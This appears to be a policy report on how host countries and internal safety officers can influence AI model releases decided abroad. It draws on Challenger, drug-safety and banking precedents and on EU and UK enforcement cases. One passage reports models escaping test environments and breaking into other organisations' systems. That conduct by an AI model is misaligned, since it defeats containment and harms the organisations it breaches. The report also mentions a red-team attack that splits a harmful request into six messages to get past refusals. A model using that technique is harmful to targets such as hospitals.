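Distance was partly to blame. Two managers understood the same call differently, and because the line was muted, NASA didn't hear that the engineers still objected. The warning also never reached the most senior officials. At around 11:30 p.m., Reinartz and his colleague Lawrence Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Texas. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director later testified that he wouldn't have launched below 53°F if he had known of the engineers' advice.

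But objecting in person didn't help. Boisjoly sat in the same room as the managers who overruled him. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, argued with Mulloy and Reinartz in person while the call was muted and again after it ended. They told him the decision was not his concern and they would pass on his points as advice.

The burden of proof probably mattered more. A contractor normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly. Lund testified that this was reversed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He couldn't, because nobody had launched in such cold. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he had no data. Under the usual rule, the missing data would have been a reason to wait. Lund said he didn't notice the reversal until several days later. If he and the other managers had stuck to their original advice, NASA would probably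 have waited, since Hardy had said he wouldn't overrule them.

The engineers might also have made a stronger case from the data they had. The commission counted O-ring damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. That evening's argument centred on flights with damage, and because one of these had taken place at 75°F, NASA's managers could doubt that cold made much difference. Safety researchers in London could make the same mistake if they reported only the attacks that worked. An executive can't tell whether splitting a request is especially dangerous without knowing how often the model refuses unsplit requests.

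Not everyone puts so much weight on that one evening. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission's emphasis on poor communication and management has dominated discussion of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that NASA had come to treat damaged O-rings as normal over several years, so its managers were following their usual practice. A rule that requires proof of safety is weaker if everyone is already used to the danger. The commission's own evidence supports part of Vaughan's account. After earlier damage, NASA had placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row without the programme's top officials knowing.

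The Rogers Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their advice to accommodate a major customer. The company effectively had a veto, but the managers who exercised it had a commercial reason to give it up. An AI company that gave its London office a veto would face a similar problem if the head of that office were also responsible for sales.

### A drug company's safety officer in the EU

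Pharmacovigilance means watching for harm from medicines after they go on sale. EU law requires every company licensed to sell a medicine there to have a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance" who lives and works in the EU, even if the company makes its decisions in New Jersey or Tokyo. This person sets up and maintains the system for collecting reports of side effects, tracks what the company knows about its medicines' risks, and deals with regulators and their inspectors. The company must report suspected serious side effects to the authorities within 15 days and less serious ones within 90.

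The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) requires the company to ensure that the qualified person has "sufficient authority to influence" its safety monitoring and the system that checks the quality of that work. The company must define the person's duties in a job description and show their place on an organisational chart. It must also demonstrate the person's authority in a file that describes its whole safety system, which regulators can inspect.

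The regulation also requires companies to keep records that let an inspector trace each decision on a safety concern, including when and how the company made it. People with no part in the work must audit the system regularly. The EU's guideline on this work, which Romania's medicines regulator adopted in NAMMD's *Decision No. 15/22.04.2013* (2013), makes managers responsible for making sure safety concerns can move up the company quickly. It also calls for all staff to know what to do if they find one.

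Authority to influence is much weaker than a veto. The qualified person can't take a medicine off the market against the company's wishes, but regulators can suspend its licence. The company therefore has a reason to listen to an employee whose job includes answering the regulators' questions. No safety researcher in an AI company's London office has a legal role like this.

Britain has accepted a weaker version since leaving the EU. *Guidance on qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance* (2021), from the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, allows the qualified person for medicines sold in the UK to live either there or in the European Economic Area. If the person lives outside the UK, the company must also name a national contact person. The regulator can telephone the contact person, but they needn't have the qualified person's authority.

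There is little good evidence on how well the system works. In 2012 British inspectors, who had legal powers, found that the Swiss company Roche had failed to check about 80,000 reports from a US patient support programme for side effects it should have reported. The reports included more than 15,000 deaths, though many of the patients were seriously ill and nobody had established that the medicines had caused the deaths. European regulators later found no reason to change their view of the medicines' benefits and risks. The requirement for a qualified person had been in force for years, but it had not ensured that information from another continent was properly assessed.

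Counting failures across companies wouldn't answer the question either. According to the MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report*, inspectors in 2017–18 chose companies partly based on the risk of their products, the complexity of their safety systems and their past record. Their findings therefore probably make the average company look worse than it is. There is also no obvious comparison group, because every company selling medicines in the EU must have a qualified person.

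### Named managers at a foreign bank's UK branch

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish individual bankers, who could say that a failure was somebody else's responsibility. The senior managers regime, which began in 2016 under amendments to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, makes that excuse harder to use. Regulators must approve the people in a bank's most important jobs, and each of those people has a written statement of their responsibilities.

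The regime also covers UK branches of foreign banks. A branch is legally part of the foreign bank, so it has no board of its own, and the regulators require an approved head of branch who answers for its regulated activities. If the branch breaks a rule, the regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but only if they show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that job could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped this requirement in 2016, before it took effect.

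Executives abroad come under the regime if they are directly responsible for what the UK branch does. An executive in New York who sets strategy for the whole bank and leaves a manager in London to carry it out normally doesn't need approval. One who makes decisions about the branch's business may need it, and then has to answer to British regulators even if they have never worked in Britain. Headquarters can therefore keep its own executives out of the regulators' reach by delegating responsibility to London on paper while keeping the real authority.

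A case at TSB shows that liability can fall on a local executive. TSB was a British subsidiary, not a branch, of the Spanish bank Sabadell. In April 2018 it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system run by another Sabadell company. The system failed, and many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that the Sabadell company was ready.

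Abarca was in much the same position as a London executive whose parent company in San Francisco says a model is ready for release. Personal liability gives such an executive a selfish reason to ask for proof before the launch. It also gives them an excuse that colleagues will accept, because nobody can expect a manager to risk a fine to keep to a schedule. But the regulators fined nobody at Sabadell, which had supplied the system. If the same thing happened at an AI company, the London executive would be fined for a decision that headquarters had largely made.

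Regulators have rarely fined senior managers, so most of the regime's effect presumably comes from what managers do to avoid a fine. Some of this is useful, such as asking for test results in writing, but some may only produce paperwork that protects the manager.

### Who must know, who can stop and who pays

| | Who must hear of a danger | Who can stop the activity | Who is personally liable |
|---|---|---|---|
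| Toyota, 2009 | The quality group in Japan, and the US regulator once Toyota had determined that there was a safety defect | The quality group in Japan, or the regulator by ordering a recall | Nobody in practice |
| Challenger, 1986 | NASA's project managers, who should have passed critical problems upwards | Thiokol's managers in practice, and NASA's senior officials | Nobody in practice |
| Medicines in the EU | The qualified person and the regulators | The company or the regulators | Mainly the company, though national laws may go further |
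| Foreign banks in the UK | The responsible senior manager and the regulators | The bank or the regulators | Senior managers who don't take reasonable steps |

The safety specialists could not stop the activity themselves in any of these cases. Thiokol's engineers came closest, but managers overruled their advice after about two hours. In medicines and banking, the local officer's influence depends on a public authority that can stop the activity. An AI company that created a similar post in London without such an authority behind it would get only part of the benefit.

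A company could still adopt several of these practices without waiting for a law. It could require proof that a model is safe enough before release and treat missing tests as a reason to wait, much as OpenAI did when it slowed its work on Astra. The executive in charge could ask each testing team by name whether it objects, since a general question to a conference call got no answer in 1986. The company could record every serious objection with the date and the reason for the decision, and let a satellite office appeal. Some AI companies already have a responsible officer, and they could appoint a deputy in London with access to all the test results.

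A company can drop any of these measures when they become expensive. Toyota departed from its own standard procedures when it cancelled the pedal change without a paper trail. Only a statute can impose a duty to inform an authority, with penalties for hiding a danger, or inspections the company can't refuse, or fines on individuals. The EU AI Act already imposes some duties of this kind on AI companies. A statute also binds competitors, which weakens the argument that a careful company would only lose ground to careless ones.

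If the law made a London safety officer personally liable for releases that executives in San Francisco control, good candidates might refuse the job, and the executives would have somebody to blame. It would be better to hold whoever directly makes the decision responsible, wherever they work, as the British rule for banks suggests. But fear of punishment can make people avoid learning about a danger or writing it down, so liability works best alongside a duty to keep records.

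The comparison with banks and medicines is limited because AI companies can generally release a model without anyone's permission. A foreign bank needs permission to take deposits in Britain, and a drug company needs a licence to sell a medicine, so regulators can make a local safety officer a condition of entry and withdraw the permission later. A safety officer at an AI company in London would therefore have a weaker authority to turn to.

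Whether a product can be recalled matters even more. Toyota could repair cars that were already on the road, and a drug company can withdraw a medicine, although some people will have been harmed by then. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can do better, because it can add a filter or switch the model off for every customer within hours. A warning from London is therefore still useful after the launch, and a system like the one for medicines would suit such a company well.

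A lab cannot recall model weights once it has published them, so the Challenger launch is the closer comparison for that kind of release. The engineers' doubts could only make a difference before lift-off, so the burden of proof matters most for such releases.

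## What legal power do host countries have over a release decided abroad?

A government has power over a model released from San Francisco mainly because the company wants to offer it in that government's country. Having a research office there adds much less. The EU, where OpenAI and Anthropic have few known safety researchers, can demand the companies' test results, examine their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking its rules on such models. Britain, where the companies have far more safety researchers, relies mostly on voluntary testing and on laws written for other purposes.

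### Customers, offices and staff

A country can have jurisdiction over a foreign company, meaning the legal authority to regulate it, if the company offers its product there, has an establishment there (a lasting presence, such as a subsidiary or branch), or employs people there. OpenAI does all three in Britain, but each gives the authorities power over something different.

A host country's legal power over a release usually depends most on whether the product is offered there. A country can set conditions on what companies supply to its residents, wherever they make it, and a company can avoid those conditions only by leaving the market. Toyota, for example, had to report defects in the cars it sold in America even though the people who decided on recalls were in Japan.

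A local establishment gives a regulator someone to send documents to, directors to question and perhaps a bank account to collect a fine from. It can also determine which country's regulator takes the lead.

When a lab employs staff in a country, that country's employment law applies, including whistleblower protection, and so does its criminal law on what they do at work. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, someone in London who knowingly breaks into a computer commits an offence even if the computer is abroad. A tester there who tried the six-message attack on a real hospital could therefore go to prison, but the Act gives nobody in Britain a say over a decision in San Francisco to release the model.

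| Law | Offering the product there | Having an establishment there | Employing staff there |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enough | Not necessary | Makes no difference |
| EU and UK data protection law | Enough for users' data | Enough for data connected with that establishment's work | Covers the staff's own data |
| UK Online Safety Act | Enough for the services it covers | Not necessary | Makes no difference |
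| Employment law | Not enough | Not enough | Usually decisive |

A host country's legal power over a release depends more on whether the lab serves users there than on whether it has an office there. If OpenAI closed its London office, British data protection law would still cover its British users. The Swiss government would have little control over the releases of a lab that employed a hundred safety researchers in Zurich but offered nothing to Swiss customers. It might still put pressure on such a lab by restricting what the researchers send abroad, as export controls do for some sensitive technology. This would hurt the lab most if headquarters depended on their work, but headquarters could keep using whatever it already had.

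### Foreign developers under the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business, even for free. A public release in the EU therefore counts, and early access for a few European customers probably does too.

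The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has systemic risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore know about a model well before its launch.

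Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The tests must include documented "adversarial testing", in which people try to make the model misbehave. The London researcher was doing this by splitting a request into six messages. If the company plans to offer the model in the EU, the law requires such work. But the company can decide whether a fault calls for a filter, a delay or neither, until a regulator disagrees.

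A developer outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. According to a summary by the EU AI Act website, the representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and cooperates with regulators. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must end the arrangement and inform the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission. This power is unusual for an outsider, but it doesn't let the representative hold back the model. The representative also needn't have tested the model. Mätzler, who wrote *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, is a lawyer whose firm represents several AI developers.

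OpenAI may not need a representative, because it names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its most capable models in the EU. The European Commission tells companies the Act requires no particular internal governance, apart from some duties for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring. A company can therefore comply without giving a European office any say over its releases.

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would have been little help to DeepMind's staff against Google's Pentagon contract.

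The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus didn't postpone the powers over general-purpose models. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

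### From a request for documents to a recall

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues aren't sufficient. The AI Office can then demand documents and information. This could help the London researcher indirectly, because a company that gives the office incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. An executive who was willing to ignore the six-message finding might hesitate to leave it out of a reply to the office.

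If documents don't settle the matter, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the office to request access to the model, including its source code, through the same kind of connection customers use or by other technical means. Before evaluating a model, the office must consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can carry out an evaluation to check the developer's compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of 60 independent scientists.

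*Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission request that a company comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request measures against a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The text doesn't require this for withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate, though a court would surely expect good evidence. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make its promises legally binding and close the matter.

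In September 2026 a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Act's wording is a little weaker. The Commission can request a withdrawal and fine a company that refuses, but Article 93 does not let officials switch off a model themselves.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the company has a right to be heard first. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

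The maximum fine, three per cent of a year's turnover, equals about eleven days' sales. A company that expects a model to bring in far more than that might launch it and risk the fine. However, a company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose almost seven times the maximum fine in sales if it were excluded for a year. The threat of withdrawal therefore probably influences executives more than the fine does, if they believe the Commission would carry it out.

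*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office had 36 staff when enforcement began. Anthropic said it had around 60 safety researchers in London alone. A small unit can choose its cases and hire outside experts, but it can't check every release by every developer.

The Act also doesn't require permission before a launch or set a deadline for the office to respond to a warning. A regulator that learned of the six-message attack a week before the release could call the company, but it would probably not complete any formal step until after the model was on sale. It has more power over the safeguards a company adds later and over the next model.

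### What the Code of Practice asks of companies

The Act sets out duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing is voluntary. A company can demonstrate compliance with Article 55 by following the Code, but one that doesn't follow it must satisfy the Commission another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral all signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

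The safety chapter regulates a company's internal affairs in more detail than the Act does. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. In one arrangement the Code accepts, a board committee oversees the risks, and an executive such as a chief risk officer supports and monitors the work of managing them. That executive must not also run research or product development. OpenAI put safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026, so it would need someone else in the monitoring role to follow this model.

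Signatories also promise to give those responsible enough staff, money, computing power and information, and to promote a healthy "risk culture". The Code's examples of such a culture include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, giving those who assess risks enough independence, and acting on internal reports. Other examples are surveying employees about whether they feel comfortable raising concerns, reminding them of the whistleblowing policy every year, and not retaliating against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

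These are examples of a good culture, so a company might plausibly claim to have one without doing everything on the list. The Code doesn't mention satellite offices either, but a London safety lead could still quote it in an argument with headquarters. If nobody in San Francisco will discuss an objection, the company is not allowing staff to challenge decisions, although it has told a regulator that it does.

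The Code's most useful requirement for a distant tester may be the Model Report, in which the company has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. The company normally has to give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale, though in some cases it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. Executives who override a warning from London would have to describe their decision to an outside body, and would find it harder to say afterwards that nobody had told them.

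Some lawyers want the AI Office to make more use of companies' commitments under the Code. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that checking whether companies keep these commitments was one way to prevent further incidents. Without such checks, a company can answer a threat to withdraw one model by saying it has already moved to another.

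### A Dublin office and the main establishment test

Data protection law gives a European office a legal reason to make decisions itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies abroad that handle the personal data of people in the EU when offering them goods or services. National authorities enforce it and can ban a company from using certain data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, compared with 3% under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

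The GDPR lets a company active in many EU countries deal with one authority if it has a "main establishment" in the EU. The authority of the country where that establishment is located takes the lead. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU. If another of its EU offices decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to get those decisions carried out, that office counts instead.

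In Opinion 04/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, clarified what happens when a company has a head office in the EU but makes its decisions in California. An EU head office counts as the main establishment only if it makes the decisions about personal data and has the power to have them implemented. If a company makes those decisions outside the EU, it has no main establishment there and no lead authority. The company has to prove that its EU head office qualifies, and the authorities can challenge its evidence.

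An American lab might have 150 people in Dublin who sell its products and answer users' privacy requests, and its privacy policy might name the Irish subsidiary as the responsible company. If executives in San Francisco still decide which conversations to use for training, the lab has no main establishment for that use of data under the Opinion. The Irish authority then can't take the lead, and authorities in all 27 member states could investigate separately. Each could order the lab to stop using data from people in its own country.

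Suppose a committee in Dublin makes the lab's decisions about training data, and engineers in California have to remove a dataset when the committee tells them to. If the lab can prove this with records, the Irish authority leads and the lab deals mainly with one regulator. The other authorities can object to the Irish authority's draft decisions, and in an urgent case one of them can act alone for up to three months.

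The test requires real authority, so an Irish address and a senior job title aren't enough. Unlike the AI Act, it therefore gives companies a commercial reason to move some real authority to a European office. But the Dublin committee would control only the use of personal data. It could delay a model trained on conversations that users hadn't agreed to share, and the Board has said that in some cases authorities could order a company to delete a model. The committee would have no say over the six-message attack, because that fault doesn't involve the lab's handling of personal data.

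The lab could also split its decisions, with its Dublin office deciding about customer accounts and its San Francisco office deciding about training. Ireland's regulator might then lead on the accounts but not on the training. The main establishment test doesn't help a researcher in London, because a London office can't be a main establishment under EU law now that Britain has left the EU.

### What Britain can do

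The AI Security Institute knows more about advanced models than any other British body, but has the least legal power over them. It tests models before and after release, but the government set it up without a right to demand a model or delay a launch. Companies agree to give it access because its testers may find faults that their own staff missed, and because refusing would look bad. But a company in a hurry could provide a model too late for thorough testing, or launch before hearing the results, without breaking any law on access.

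In July 2024 the UK government promised legislation that would place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, had proposed his own bill to create an AI regulator, but bills from individual members seldom become law without the government's support.

Two existing laws are enforceable. One is British data protection law, which has much the same reach as the GDPR. The regulator can order a company to stop using personal data or fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Britain has its own regulator, so OpenAI has to answer to it whatever happens in Dublin.

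The Online Safety Act 2023 covers foreign services that target British users or have a significant number of them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It can also ask a court to make internet providers block a service, which doesn't require the company's cooperation. This power is more direct than any that *Article 93* gives the Commission.

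Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act for social media and search engines. Ofcom has explained that the Act covers chatbots if they let users share content with one another or search several websites, so some chatbots fall outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap. The Act's duties mostly concern illegal material and harm to children. Software for breaking into a hospital's computers might sometimes fall under these duties, but Ofcom has no general power to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

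British ministers can also block or set conditions on takeovers that threaten national security, under a law that took full effect in January 2022. Google bought DeepMind eight years earlier, so the law didn't apply. If it had, ministers could have considered requiring some decisions to stay in London, but only on national security grounds. The law covers changes in who controls a company or its assets, so ministers can't use it to stop a release once the buyer is in control.

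### Models that stay inside the company

Laws that apply only when a company offers a product work badly for models it keeps internal. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A lab in San Francisco could use its most capable model for months to write code and run experiments without giving anyone in Europe access.

The problem arose in practice in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies by December. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers doubt the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing.

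The Commission told Soares that developers' duties last from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this reading because it requires developers to address risks from a model's development as well as its use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model weakens this reading, since it excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, pointed out to Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market.

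The two readings conflict less for a model that the company later releases in the EU, because the Commission can then reasonably ask how the company managed the risks before that release. The Commission has a much weaker case for asking this about a model that never reaches European customers.

The Commission might still win because the Act's exemption for testing doesn't include "testing in real world conditions". A lab would answer that it had planned a test in a closed environment and the model got out by accident. The Commission could reply that a test becomes a real-world one when the model can reach the internet, whatever the lab intended. The Act's definition of real-world testing seems to be written for planned trials, which favours the lab.

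The other way is through Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that guides how courts read the law. It exempts a company's purely internal use of its own model only if that use isn't essential for providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a product sold in Europe might well be essential to it. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But a recital can't create a duty that the articles leave out, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give it.

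California has a better claim than any host country to regulate how developers use their models internally. Its SB 53 requires large developers to cover internal use in their safety frameworks, and the models, executives and computers may all be under its jurisdiction. A London researcher worried about internal use might therefore find the most relevant rule in California law, though that law probably doesn't protect them if they invoke it.

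### Collecting a fine in California

A host country can easily enforce a decision only if the company has property or business there that it could lose. Courts in EU member states can enforce a European Commission fine against a company's property in the EU, such as its bank accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both have European offices and customers, so they would find such a fine hard to ignore.

A host country may be unable to collect a fine if all the company's assets are in America. California's statute on recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties, and American courts have traditionally refused to collect penalties for foreign governments. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company without a European office, left several European data protection fines unpaid. An office in the host country matters more for collecting a fine than for establishing jurisdiction,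 because it gives the authorities something to seize. A safety team in London could therefore make its company slightly easier to punish, even though the team has no part in the decision that led to the fine.

Withdrawing a model from the EU wouldn't stop people elsewhere from using it against a European hospital. Rules on how a company develops a model can have wider effects, because a company usually trains and tests a model once for the whole world. A test that the EU requires therefore also benefits users in Texas. Lawyers call this spread of European standards the Brussels effect. A filter is easier to confine to one region, though a company may find it simpler to run the same one everywhere.

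### Opposition from Washington

The American government can discourage host countries from using their powers. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. That month President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and regulations aimed at American companies. In August he threatened countries that had digital taxes or rules with further tariffs and limits on their access to American chips.

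American regulators can also pressure the companies directly. In August 2025, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission warned technology companies that they might break American law if they weakened Americans' privacy or security to satisfy foreign rules, and he gave the Online Safety Act as one example. His main concerns were censorship and encryption, and a better filter against hospital attacks wouldn't weaken anyone's security. But executives who don't want to apply a European safeguard worldwide could use the warning as an excuse.

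These threats haven't stopped European enforcement altogether. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abusing its position in online advertising, despite Trump's objections. Britain is probably more exposed, because its economy is roughly a fifth the size of the EU's and a company would lose less by leaving. A British minister who wanted to delay an American model would have to weigh the danger against the risk of a trade dispute and the chance that OpenAI or Anthropic would put its next few hundred jobs outside London.

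## What happened when host-country authorities intervened?

On several occasions, authorities outside the US have got an AI company to block access from a country, delay a launch or limit a feature, sometimes within days. The companies mostly confined the costly changes to the country or region that demanded them and kept offering much the same product elsewhere. There is no public evidence that safety staff in a satellite office affected any of these outcomes. Most of the cases concern personal data or illegal images, so they are indirect evidence of how a company would respond if a regulator learned of the six-message attack.

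### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on this data, told people too little about it and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so the Garante could act without waiting for another country's regulator to take the lead. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

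The Garante then listed its conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after the block. OpenAI made three main changes. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or over 13 with a parent's consent. People in Europe got a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Users everywhere could turn off chat history, which also kept those conversations out of training. The history setting was probably a small concession, since business customers wanted something similar and OpenAI may have been planning it anyway.

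The formal case took far longer and achieved less. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Almost three years after the original order, the Garante's only lasting results were the changes OpenAI had made in the first four weeks.

### Google and Meta wait for the Irish regulator

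Google opened its chatbot Bard to people in the US and Britain in March 2023 and to about 180 countries and territories in May, but not to the EU, where it planned to launch in June. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which takes the lead on Google in the EU, objected that it had not received an assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch until 13 July, about a month later than planned. It gave users more information and more control over their data, and promised to report back after three months. The regulator never had to issue an order, and people outside the EU used Bard throughout.

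Google released Bard in Britain on the first day, although Britain's data protection law was nearly the same as the EU's and DeepMind was based in London. DeepMind hadn't built Bard, so its researchers may have had no part in the decision. Still, hosting Google's most important overseas laboratory didn't make Britain's launch more cautious than America's.

Meta's pause lasted much longer. In the spring of 2024 the company told European users that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts from 26 June. The campaign group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries, and the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait. Meta agreed on 14 June. It also held back its AI assistant, arguing that without local data it could only offer Europeans a second-rate product. In September 2024 Meta announced that it would resume its plans in Britain, with a simpler objection form. The assistant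 reached the EU in March 2025 with fewer features, and training on EU users' posts began that May, more than eleven months after the pause began.

Meanwhile, Meta kept training on Americans' posts. In July 2024 it also announced that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, saying that European regulation was too unpredictable, though no regulator had asked it to withhold them. Researchers at Meta's Paris laboratory had built much of the first Llama model, but companies in Paris could not use the new ones. The laboratory's technical importance evidently didn't win France better treatment.

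### Grok's training data in the Irish High Court

The Irish regulator was less patient with X, the social network owned by Elon Musk. On 7 May 2024 X had begun using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, and it didn't offer users a way to opt out until July. In early August the regulator used, for the first time, its power to ask the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order. It was worried partly because X was about to release a new version of Grok.

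On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. Grok-2 came out on 13 August, while the case was still open. On 4 September, X made the commitment permanent and the regulator ended the case. The court action restricted X's use of some data but did not change Grok-2's launch date. In April 2025, the regulator opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training.

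X's promise covered only European users' posts. But if the company trains one version of Grok for the whole world, later versions will lack those posts everywhere.

### Grok's sexualised images

Around the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Britain, the European Commission and France opened cases against the company.

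Ofcom, the British regulator, was the quickest of the three. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). X first limited image editing to paying subscribers, but according to TechSpot this stopped free users only when they asked Grok in a public reply. The feature still worked on X's website and in its app.

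On 14 January X announced two further limits, which DW quoted. The Grok account would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X would also stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images were illegal. The next afternoon The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures by clicking on them.

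Ofcom was only partly responsible for these limits. Malaysia and Indonesia had already blocked Grok, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. Three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, and California's attorney general opened an investigation on the day of X's announcement. Removal from the app stores would probably have hurt X more than any British fine.

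The partly local remedy also matches what British law requires. When Ofcom opened the case, it explained that the Online Safety Act doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. Ofcom announced a similar local commitment from X on a different subject in May 2026, when the company agreed to withhold accounts run by banned terrorist organisations from users in the UK.

In February 2026 Ofcom said it couldn't investigate whether the standalone Grok service had created illegal images, because of the gap in the Act's coverage of chatbots. It could examine only what happened on X. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom then planned its own audit for February and March, in which researchers would test Grok on X using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled.

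By October the investigation had also led X to stop some accounts without a verified age from seeing pornography. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom found the problem, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content, but nine months after opening it had not issued even a provisional decision. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, though it is unclear who tested this.

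The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a "critical stress test" of the law in practice. The law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and she found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok. One had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". If she is right, the Commission could have objected to the missing assessment before the scandal.

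French prosecutors used criminal law. On 3 February police searched X's Paris office with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk didn't attend an interview on 20 April. Prosecutors then passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, Reuters reported in *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In late August one of the prosecutors, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for them to be placed under formal investigation in a forthcoming book, Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*.

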